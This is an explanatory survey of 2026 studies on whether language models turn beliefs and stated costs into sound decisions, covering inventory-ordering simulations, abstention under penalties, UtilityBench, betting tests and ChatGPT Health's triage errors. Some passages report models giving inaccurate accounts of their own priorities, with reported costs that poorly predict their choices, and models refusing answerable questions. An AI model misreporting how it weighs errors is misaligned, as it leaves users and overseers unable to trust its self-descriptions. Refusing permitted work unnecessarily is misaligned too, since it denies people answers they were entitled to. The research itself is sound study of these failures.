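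A model can order the wrong quantity because it has a wrong belief about demand or deliveries, or because it fails to act on a correct one. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tried to separate these causes with a simulated electronics importer. Each week for 26 weeks, a model read reports on sales, shipping, suppliers and product quality, wrote down what it thought was happening and placed an order. Problems such as a congested port or a surge in demand were hidden, so the model had to infer them from the reports. A missing unit cost $20 and holding a unit for a week cost $1, so the target quantile was about 95 percent.

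Deb and Krishnan compared each model's costs with those of two automated policies. The fixed rule ignores the warning signs and orders up to a set level. The probabilistic policy uses the same reports as the model to update the probability of each hidden problem, then picks the cheapest action across about 200 simulated futures. A skill score of 0 means the model's costs equaled the fixed rule's, and 1 means they equaled the probabilistic policy's.

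| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models detected problems about equally often, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed widely. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on average than a rule that does not use the reports.

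Language models have erred by ordering both too little and too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized that the port was congested but stopped ordering by sea because it counted 104 units stuck in transit as available stock. It finished with four weeks of empty shelves, each costing more than $650. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in its freight rate for four weeks, flying in stock and ordering 80 units by sea, although it already had 117 units on the way and was selling about 20 a week.

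Shortages were more common in weeks when a model had correctly named a problem than in weeks when it had missed one. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 34 and 19 percent. Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to get through without a shortage, and a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier, so the difference doesn't show that noticing problems causes shortages.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models understood the situation but failed to act on it properly. The evidence for a gap between diagnosis and action is good, but wrong beliefs may still explain some of that gap. The probabilistic policy used the exact probability that each problem would persist, whereas the models received only a description in words. A model can correctly write "the port is congested" and still badly underestimate how long the congestion will last. Asking it for the probability that the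 port would clear within two weeks would show whether this was the problem. The study also never varied the cost of a shortage, so it can't show how strongly the models respond to costs.

### Models from late 2026

Teams of newer models can run a simulated supply chain at lower cost than people, though a simple ordering rule is harder to beat. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* describes simulations in which teams of agents based on GPT-5 or Llama 4 had costs up to 67 percent lower than those of more than 100 undergraduates.

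Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four recent models in a simulated supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and a factory. Each model ran all four companies, but each company's agent had access only to that company's records. A unit of unmet demand cost 1 a day and a unit in stock cost 0.5, so an agent should accept a shortage about a third of the time. Partway through, the agents received a warning that a typhoon had a 50 percent chance of closing the importer's port for three days. A later update either raised the chance to 70 percent or lowered it to 30 percent.

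| Model | Extra cost with no storm, compared with a simple rule | Extra units ordered when the chance rose to 70% | Change in expected cost from having warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 33.1 | +169 |

Even with no storm, the two Claude models had much higher costs than the simple rule, mainly because they held too much stock. All four models still had lower costs than a rule fitted to the behavior of human players.

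A warning should never raise the expected cost of a perfectly rational agent, since the agent can ignore it. In the best response tested, only the importer added stock, equal to half the expected shortage, and the warnings reduced expected cost by about 8. Adding the whole expected shortage led to 14 extra orders across the chain, and three of the four models ordered far more than that. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, drawing goods away from the importer just before its supply was cut. The cost increases for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol could be due to chance, but the warnings raised costs for both Claude models in all ten demand sequences.

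Claude Sonnet 5.5's largest losses came from poor tracking of goods already on the way. Its agents gave those goods at most 27 percent of the weight they gave to stock on hand, so they kept ordering during the port closure. This mistake differs from misjudging the cost of a shortage, although it also leads to too many orders. The models ran at a low reasoning setting and had to reply with an order and a one-sentence reason, so they may do better with more time to think.

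Results are very different when a model designs an ordering method. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave models a complete mathematical description of a stock problem and a place to run code. On 19 problems with fixed delivery times, GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions matched or beat the best published method every time and lowered costs by 1.3 percent on average. It also wrote a single program for the whole class of problems, which beat the best tuned alternative on every new problem, including ones with different shortage costs. The program from GPT-5.1, released eight months earlier, had costs about twice as high as the best alternative on new problems with fixed delivery times.

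Strong models can therefore set up the calculation that turns costs into orders, and with tools they can carry it out. Baek's problems specified the costs and the demand clearly, and the model could test its solution before submitting it. An agent that must give a number each day may never start that calculation.

### Anchoring, poor arithmetic or caution?

*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) describes models as having a "bias towards the mean" and hands the calculation to an outside solver. But several faults can produce orders near the mean, and they call for different remedies. The table shows what each would do to the original meal order, with an expected turnout of 100 and a standard deviation of 30:

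| Possible fault | Surplus nine times as bad | Equal costs | Shortage nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best order) | 62 | 100 | 138 |
| Anchoring: moves only halfway from the mean | 81 | 100 | 119 |
| Treats shortages as three times as bad as stated | 80 | 120 | 154 |
| Treats surpluses as three times as bad as stated | 46 | 80 | 120 |
| Always adds 20 meals | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A test with only one cost ratio can't identify the fault. When a shortage is nine times as bad as a surplus, an anchoring agent orders 119 meals, and an agent that gives too much weight to waste orders 120. When a surplus is nine times as bad, the anchoring agent's orders look like those of an agent that gives too much weight to shortages. Testing with equal costs separates these faults, because anchoring then causes no error, while giving too much weight to either side still does.

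On this reading, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast behave more as if they keep a large buffer whatever the costs. GPT-5 Mini stays closer to the center, which could be anchoring or neglect of the costs. Under uniform demand, GPT-4 and GPT-4o looked as if they kept a fixed buffer, since both ordered about 20 to 30 units above the mean whether the profit margin was high or low.

If poor arithmetic is the cause, a model's orders should scatter around the best one, or its errors should disappear when it has a calculator. Poor arithmetic probably affected LLaMA-8B's orders, because that model sometimes miscalculated the fraction in the formula. It is a less likely explanation for current models, which can prove difficult theorems, although a model that answers immediately may not do the arithmetic at all.

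Overconfidence is harder to rule out, because an agent that believes the standard deviation is 15 would place the same three orders as the anchoring agent. Asking each agent for its 90 percent quantile would distinguish them. The overconfident agent would answer 119, while the anchoring agent would answer 138 but still order 119.

A good experiment would therefore give the model a known distribution, a single order and immediate delivery, and vary the cost ratio from well below one to well above it. Separate queries would ask which quantile the costs call for, how many meals that quantile represents, and how many meals to order. A wrong quantile would show that the model lacks the rule or doesn't apply it. A wrong number for the right quantile would show an error in arithmetic or in how the model represents the distribution. If both answers are right but the order is wrong, the model can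 work out the right quantity but doesn't order it.

A skewed quantity, such as the repair time described earlier, would also show which center the model's orders are biased toward. The experimenter should repeat every test with and without a calculator, and with neutral labels in place of the words "shortage" and "surplus". If the neutral labels remove the error, the model is probably reacting to the words rather than the costs.

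No one seems to have published this experiment for models from late 2026. A developer can run a rough version before letting an agent place real orders, by giving it the same forecast twice and swapping the shortage and surplus costs the second time. If the forecast is a bell curve, the two orders should be equally far from the mean, on opposite sides. If the orders are nearly the same, the agent is ignoring the costs.

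## Do language models become more cautious when a wrong answer costs more?

Language models hardly become more cautious about answering questions when the prompt raises the penalty for a wrong answer. They often keep answering even when the penalty is so high that, given their stated confidence, they should abstain. However, some recent reasoning models respond perfectly to stated penalties when the decision concerns an outside event and the evidence is simple.

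### Raising the penalty

Wang and colleagues tested ten models with a prompt that offered 1 point for a correct answer, deducted λ points for a wrong one and gave zero for abstaining. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which raises the threshold derived earlier, λ/(1 + λ), from 9 percent confidence to 99 percent. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

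The abstention rate barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. The models' stated confidence didn't change either, which is correct, because the chance of being right doesn't depend on the penalty. The models erred by answering even when they reported doubt. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, only 12 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2-Think's decisions to answer or abstain were right given its stated confidence.

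To compare results across penalties, the researchers divided each score by 1 + λ. On this scale, a model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus λ/(1 + λ), the minimum confidence that justifies answering. At a penalty of 10, for example, a model that is right 30 percent of the time scores 0.30 − 0.91 = −0.61. A model that always abstains scores zero.

The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. These are some of the results for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more:

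| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score with the correct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The remaining loss comes from overconfidence, and a correct threshold can't help a model that claims to be 99 percent sure of its wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average calibration error of 73 points on these questions. Overconfidence can also make a model look consistent. Gemini's choices agreed with its stated confidence 62 percent of the time, more than any other model's, because it so often claimed enough confidence to justify answering.

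The improvement is also weaker evidence than it seems that the models' stated confidence is useful, because when penalties are high and the questions are very hard, almost any rule that makes a model abstain more will raise its score. GPT-5-nano probably came closest to zero because its stated confidence was so low that the rule made it abstain nearly every time. The results on GPQA Diamond are better evidence, because there the correct threshold lifted three models above zero at high penalties. The best score was only 0.007, but at a penalty of 10 even a perfect model would score 0.09.

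On GSM8K, applying the threshold slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score. The model answered nearly all of these easy questions correctly, but its confidence was too low, so the threshold withheld many correct answers.

The instruction to "provide your best answer" may have encouraged the models to answer. Wang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to abstain when not confident enough, but it made almost no difference. The longer prompt still contained the instruction to give the best answer, and it didn't state the confidence threshold, so the models had to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for 91 percent confidence.

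Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real confidence may also differ from the number it states. If its real confidence is higher, answering is less inconsistent than it looks, though it still loses points. Confidence seems to affect whether a model abstains. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues described earlier, artificially lowering a model's internal confidence made it abstain more. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, the penalty had almost no effect on abstention.

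### When some errors matter more than others

Users rarely state a penalty before each question, but some wrong answers do far more harm than others. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Half of the questions have answers and come from 17 existing datasets. The other half have no definite answer, for example because they leave out essential information or rest on a false premise. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses that question's penalty, and refusing an answerable question loses 2 points.

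Language models judged the costs by comparing four questions at a time and picking the ones on which a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on it. Lei and colleagues combined the judgments on about 19,000 sets of four using a Bradley-Terry model, which finds the scores that best explain these choices. They then set the median cost at 2, which gave a range from 0.07 to 105. For example, the cost is 14.6 for a question with too little information to decide which drug to give for hand tremors, and 0.9 for one about the body symmetry of an obscure organism.

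The overall score runs from 0 for the worst possible performance to 1 for the best. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 percent of the answerable questions, the most of the 20 models tested, but it refused only 62 percent of the unanswerable ones and scored 0.73. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.82. It correctly answered 62 percent of the answerable questions and refused 92 percent of the unanswerable ones.

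The main comparison used each model's lowest reasoning setting. Lei and colleagues also tested four models with more reasoning, which made all four more accurate but also more willing to answer unanswerable questions:

| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% → 77% | 79% → 63% | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% → 76% | 86% → 68% | 0.73 → 0.73 |
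| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68% → 75% | 85% → 76% | 0.77 → 0.77 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% → 74% | 82% → 58% | 0.75 → 0.69 |

A model with a low score may still have accounted for the harm an error would do. The prompts never stated that harm, so the model had to estimate it, and its estimate may have differed from the judges'. The most direct evidence on caution comes from comparing Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol by subject. Neither model's losses from unnecessary refusals rose noticeably in subjects where errors were more harmful, which suggests that each was about equally cautious in every subject.

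The order of the costs seems reasonable. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the models' ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on the judgments of 25 graduate students. The sizes of the costs are harder to trust, because a Bradley-Terry score depends on how consistently judges pick one question over another, which doesn't measure how much more harm a wrong answer would do. If every judge agreed that a wrong drug dose was slightly worse than a wrong legal deadline, the method could still assign the two very different costs, and comparing rankings wouldn't reveal the problem.

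The refusal cost of 2 is also debatable. Under the earlier rule for costly abstention, a model that knows a question is answerable needs 81 percent confidence to answer at the hand-tremor error cost of 14.6. When the error cost is at or below the median of 2, the model should guess however unsure it is. Few users would want an assistant to guess that freely, especially if they could easily ask someone else.

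The unanswerable questions make refusing much more attractive. Suppose a question has the median cost and the model thinks it is equally likely to be answerable or unanswerable. Refusing earns 1 half the time and loses 2 half the time. Answering has the same expected score even if the model is certain to be right whenever an answer exists, so any further doubt makes refusing better. A good score therefore depends heavily on spotting unanswerable questions, which is a different skill from becoming more careful as the cost of an error rises. The two models that refused the most unanswerable questions had the two highest overall scores.

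Lei and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed fairly stable when the penalty for refusing was between 0.5 and 4. The ranking changed substantially at penalties of 16 or more, where models that answer more often, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, moved up.

### Acting differently on the same belief

A model's action can also change when its belief and the costs stay almost the same. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models gave a forecast 6.5 percent of the time when they saw only the question, and 54 percent of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Yet with the panel, their stated probabilities were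 on average only 7.7 points away from 50 percent, up from 4.7 without it.

Invented data had about the same effect as real data. In a second test, on 24 price questions, the models gave forecasts 24.5 percent of the time with a sparse panel, 37.6 percent with a full panel of real data and 36.8 percent with a full panel of invented data. The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 4 percent with the sparse panel to 63 percent with the full one, while four models never gave a forecast and three nearly always did.

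The prompt didn't say how bad a wrong or needless forecast would be, so declining may not have been the only right choice. A model might reasonably answer "53 percent" when a client asks for its view, and a detailed panel could suggest that the client wants an analysis. Most of the forecasts were also close to 50 percent. When Aggarwal counted only those at least 15 points away from it, the forecasting rate with the full panel fell from 54 to 7.5 percent.

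The forecasts were still worse than always saying 50 percent, with an average Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250. When the models were first asked to judge whether the outcome was predictable, they called it unpredictable 90 percent of the time, and then gave a forecast in only 0.4 percent of those cases.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Betting is a more direct test, because the odds determine which action a belief supports. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of future events. In a separate query, they gave each model money to bet at a prediction market's odds. If a model gives an event a 60 percent chance and the market odds imply 40 percent, the model should bet on it. Each model bet on the side favored by its stated probability at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models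 often chose the other side in a majority of their bets. Pal and colleagues call this mismatch the action-belief gap.

Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin in a warm-up test, so they seemed able to do the task. But the coin test can't detect the natural mistake of betting on the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. If a model estimates an event's probability at 60 percent and the market price implies 80 percent, the model should bet against the event, even though its own estimate makes the event more likely than not. This mistake could account for some of the contradictory bets.

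The gap also appeared in ordinary assistant behavior. Pal and colleagues gave models a search tool to use only when unsure, and the models' use of it matched their stated doubts only moderately well. When a user challenged their answers, models sometimes abandoned ones they were confident in and defended ones they doubted. Better-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent, as the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17. That estimate is very imprecise because it comes from seven models. The newest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

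In most real decisions, an observer doesn't know how much weight the model gives each kind of error, and almost any single choice is reasonable under some weighting. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, derives two tests that don't require knowing the weights. One checks whether the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model has. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If the diagnosed group turns out to be ill more often, the model's choices reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. The other test checks whether the model becomes more likely to diagnose the disease as its stated probability rises.

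Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, on four diagnosis tasks. In all 16 combinations, the choices contained information missing from the stated probabilities. The amount was small for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Adding their choices to their stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5 or 6 percent on average, compared with 15 percent for Llama. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the choices were consistent with a preference for diagnosis that never weakens as the model's stated risk rises.

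Stated probabilities are therefore an incomplete but useful guide to what these models will do. The two tests can show that a stable belief could explain a model's choices, but not that the model takes into account how harmful each error would be. A model could pass both while treating a missed disease as no worse than a false alarm, whatever its user said about the harm of each.

A model can also act on a stated belief that is badly wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a chess variant in which the winner is the first to capture the opponent's secretly chosen royal piece. The model 62 times captured a piece to which it had given at least a 50 percent chance of being the royal one, and it was right once. Part of the reason is that a piece left open to capture is less likely to be the royal one. An agent that acts only when its confidence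 is high will face the same danger, because the cases it selects include those where it is most overconfident.

### Stated costs and outside events

The strongest evidence that models can respond to costs comes from *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models a table of past cases, stated the cost of each error, and asked for a yes-or-no decision about a new case. The costs corresponded to nine decision thresholds. In a separate query, they asked for the probability of the event. They had built the data themselves, so they knew the true probability and the best action.

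This let them divide each avoidable loss into a part caused by a wrong belief and a part caused by a wrong choice given that belief. Suppose acting needlessly costs 3 and failing to act when needed costs 7, so the threshold for acting is 30 percent. If the true probability is 40 percent, acting has an expected cost of 1.8 and holding back has an expected cost of 2.8. When a model holds back, the extra 1.0 comes from its belief if it reported 20 percent, and from its choice if it reported 40 percent.

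On cases with at most one feature to consider, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made the best choice at every threshold, as did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. On cases with five features, the reasoning models' losses came mainly from wrong beliefs. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made many wrong choices even on simple cases. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability, it still chose the correct action only 87 to 90 percent of the time.

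Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar divide in choices between gambles. They compared 20 models with an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1, while those of conversational models correlated at below 0.5. The conversational models' choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups.

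The experiment used only three pairs of gambles. Its benchmark is risk-neutral, so a sensibly cautious model could score badly. Real decisions usually involve something more like a history of payoffs than stated probabilities. When given a history instead of probabilities, all the leading models moved away from the benchmark, although most reasoning models moved only a little.

### Why the results differ

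The use of newer models doesn't fully explain the difference between these results, because Gemini 3 Flash was tested in both kinds of experiment. It answered far too often in Wang and colleagues' experiment but made the right choice every time on Sun and colleagues' simple cases. Reasoning effort may explain part of this gap, since Sun and colleagues used a high setting for that model and GPT-5.5's results show how much reasoning can matter.

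But more reasoning made models in UtilityBench answer more questions that they should have refused. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a stated penalty for wrong answers, but not to detect when a question has no answer.

Judging one's own answer is probably also harder than judging an outside event. In Sun and colleagues' task, the model can estimate the probability by counting past cases. A model that has just worked out an answer has no such record, and the reasoning that led it to a wrong answer may also make that answer look right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested overestimated its chance of succeeding at a task, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. This difficulty in judging their own answers helps explain why models state too much confidence, but not why they answer even when their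 stated confidence is too low to justify answering.

That second failure may have more to do with how the prompt presents the choice. In Sun and colleagues' task, both actions are ordinary replies, whereas in Wang and colleagues' task, abstaining means not doing the main thing the prompt asks for. The wording can matter a great deal. In UtilityBench, a hint to answer only when they had sufficient information and confidence raised all four tested models' scores by 0.07 to 0.13. Asking the models to weigh the consequences of an error before answering raised two of the scores by at least 0.10 and barely changed the other two. Aggarwal found in pilot runs that describing 50 percent as a "coin flip" suppressed the effect of the market panel.

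Models may still make poor decisions when the uncertainty is about an outside event and the costs are clearly stated. Sun and colleagues note that, in related research, models tended to follow their own priorities even when a user had specified different ones.

A cleaner comparison would use the same model, reasoning setting and penalties for two decisions. The model would first decide whether to submit its own answer, and then, in a new conversation, whether to accept the same answer from somebody else. If the penalties made it more cautious only in the second case, its difficulty would be doubting its own work. If it ignored them in both cases, its difficulty would be taking the penalties into account.

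### Does accuracy scoring teach models to guess?

In a widely cited explanation, Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that models tend not to abstain because evaluating them by accuracy rewards guessing. Most benchmarks, like the ordinary exam described earlier, don't penalize wrong answers. Developers who train and select models to do well on such benchmarks will tend to produce models that guess.

The explanation predicts a general habit of answering, which Wang and colleagues observed on all three sets of questions. It could also account for the effect of reasoning in UtilityBench, if developers train models to reason mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

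This explanation doesn't account for why a model would ignore a penalty stated plainly in the prompt. A student who has only taken exams without negative marking can still read the instructions on one that has it, and should then leave some questions blank. The explanation also has to assume that the model's habit of answering is strong enough to override the instructions. Wang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a better prompt and failed, which supports that assumption, but the effect of the hint in UtilityBench counts against it.

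Models also do not answer everything. Aggarwal's models gave a forecast for only 6.5 percent of the bare share-price questions, where the prompt offered an acceptable way to decline. Refusal rates also vary widely between models, although their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. In UtilityBench, models refused between 59 and 92 percent of the unanswerable questions. Accuracy scoring may well push all models toward guessing, but other parts of their training must affect how much they guess.

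## How do language models weigh errors when nobody states the costs?

Researchers can estimate how a language model weighs one error against another from the choices it makes when nobody states how bad each error is. In emergency triage, every model tested this way acts as if missing an emergency is the worse error, but how much worse varies widely between models. Models' descriptions of their priorities often predict their choices poorly.

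### Working back from choices to costs

The method uses the yes-or-no threshold rule in reverse, inferring the cost ratio from the model's choices. Suppose a model refers a patient exactly when it puts the chance of an emergency above 20 percent. Those choices are right for someone who regards a missed emergency as four times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so the model's implied cost ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

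Real choices are less tidy. A model may refer one patient at 15 percent and keep another at home at 25 percent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by fitting a logit formula, which economists use to explain choices that are partly random. They ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. The formula assumes that an action becomes more likely as its expected cost falls relative to the alternatives. For a choice between referring a patient and not referring, it is

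chance of referring = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), with d = [c_FN × p − c_FP × (1 − p)] / β,

where p is the stated probability of an emergency, c_FN and c_FP are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and β measures how random the choices are. A computer then finds the costs that make the observed choices most likely.

For example, a model might refer 27 percent of the patients it gives a 10 percent chance of an emergency, 50 percent of those it gives a 20 percent chance, and 73 percent of those it gives a 30 percent chance. With β set to 1, the best-fitting costs are 8 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm, which is again a ratio of four.

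An observer can infer the ratio of the costs from the choices, but not their size. Costs of 16 and 4 with a β of 2 would produce the same percentages, so the observer can't tell whether the model assigns high costs to both errors and chooses erratically, or assigns lower costs to both and chooses less erratically.

Even the ratio can't be determined exactly if a model always makes the same choice. If a model refers everyone, and the lowest probability it states is 5 percent, its ratio could be 19 or any higher number.

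The estimate also depends on the stated probabilities. If the stated probability is 20 percent but the model acts on a belief of 40 percent, its true ratio is 1.5 instead of four. Random errors matter much less than a consistent bias like this. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent on average, the typical recovered ratio changed by at most 2.5 percent.

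The separate conversations matter because some models' stated probabilities changed when the prompt mentioned costs. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities typically moved by 22 percentage points, compared with 10 points when the researchers repeated the original question. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 11 and 9 points.

### Reported and recovered costs in four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the method to the diagnosis tasks from the tests of stated probabilities described earlier: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so the researchers also inferred the cost of deferring relative to a false positive.

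They then asked each model what costs it would use. For each case, they worked out the best action given the model's stated probability and a set of costs, and checked whether the model had chosen it. The table shows how often it had:

| Model | Using the costs the model reported | Using the costs recovered from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
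| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The models tended to overstate how much more heavily they weighed a miss than a false positive. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general made little difference overall, with matches of 28 to 60 percent.

The comparison favors the recovered costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were trying to explain. In some tasks the models also almost always deferred, a policy that is very easy to match with a deferral cost near zero. This is probably why the recovered costs matched 98.6 percent of the diabetes decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its reported costs matched none.

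For Llama, the recovered costs did better overall only because of the diabetes task. In the other three tasks, the costs it reported for specific patients matched its decisions more often. (This is possible because the logit fit doesn't maximize the number of exact matches.) The evidence that models misdescribe their own priorities is therefore much stronger for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning than for Llama.

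Stating the costs in the prompt usually moved the recovered ratios in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Yamin and colleagues measured progress in doublings, so a model that starts at a ratio of 2, is told to use 8 and reaches 4 has gone halfway. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, within 20 percent of the required distance. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way more often than any other model.

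The researchers also predicted how much each instruction would reduce the losses from wrong decisions if the model adopted the stated costs exactly and its beliefs stayed the same. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs inferred from the new decisions. They conclude that the instructions fell short mainly because the models adopted the stated costs imperfectly. That seems plausible, but part of the improvement is automatic because the second predictions used costs fitted to the same decisions they were predicting.

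Giving a model a probability also changed its implied costs. When the prompt included the true probability of disease, the models deferred less, as if deferring now had a higher cost. The effect was similar when the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate. Predictions based on the assumption that the true probability would change only a model's beliefs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits of providing it, compared with 0.75 for predictions that allowed the costs to change as well.

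The models' priorities may still be stable. The prompt gave a probability that "has been estimated" but didn't identify the source, so a model could not know that the number was its own. A doctor who privately suspects a 30 percent risk might defer to get a second opinion, then decide at once after receiving an outside estimate of 30 percent. Deferring is less useful once someone else seems to have done the analysis.

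### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that offers guidance on symptoms and how urgently to seek care. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 short patient descriptions (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). These covered 30 clinical scenarios, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers made 16 variants of each description by changing the patient's race and sex and by adding remarks, such as a friend's reassurance, and barriers to care, such as limited insurance.

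For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had decided which answers were acceptable. When the emergency department was the only acceptable answer, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52 percent).

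It also erred in the opposite direction, advising a doctor's visit for 65 percent of the patients who could have stayed at home. It did best on the two middle levels of urgency, with 93 and 77 percent correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that a bias toward the middle of the scale was a main cause, which would resemble the pull-to-center effect in stock ordering. But a system could also produce this pattern if it tended to avoid both leaving patients at home and sending them to the emergency department, which are separate decisions with different costs.

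The borderline cases are further evidence of reluctance to recommend emergency care. In 24 of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the appointment 73 percent of the time. Those answers weren't errors, but a system that gave much more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary referrals would probably have chosen the emergency department in most of these cases.

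An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test did not represent the way people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). OpenAI also said in a news release, cited by Healthcare Brew (2026), that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment." Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such services act as triage tools for millions of people regardless of any disclaimers.

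### Poor judgment or low priority?

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues reused the vignettes to find out whether ChatGPT Health had failed to recognize emergencies or had given too little weight to missing them. They tested six models at three reasoning levels each, asking separately for the probability of an emergency and a yes-or-no referral decision. One was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health at the time.

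Their main analysis excluded the 24 borderline vignettes, leaving 64 emergency cases and 512 others. ChatGPT Health had caught 48 percent of the emergencies and unnecessarily referred about 10 percent of the other patients. With no stated priorities, the other models in the main comparison (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5) caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12 to 28 percent of the other patients.

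Whether ChatGPT Health's balance of errors is worse depends partly on how common emergencies are. A hypothetical competitor at the worst end of both ranges would catch 94 percent of emergencies and unnecessarily refer 28 percent of other patients. On these 576 cases, ChatGPT Health would do less total harm than that competitor only if a missed emergency were less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If only 1 percent of users had an emergency, that threshold would be about 39 times, because there would be far more people to refer unnecessarily for each emergency caught. Many people would still prefer the competitor, but the choice would be less obvious.

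All the models were good at telling emergencies from other cases. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they assigned the higher probability to the emergency at least 95 percent of the time. Yamin and colleagues therefore suspect that the differences in performance come mostly from the models' implied priorities rather than their diagnostic ability.

Yamin and colleagues' evidence only partly fits this explanation. A simple threshold on GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same false-alarm rate. No cost ratio can justify missing more emergencies without avoiding any false alarms. They acknowledge this shortfall and suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have followed a consistent set of priorities.

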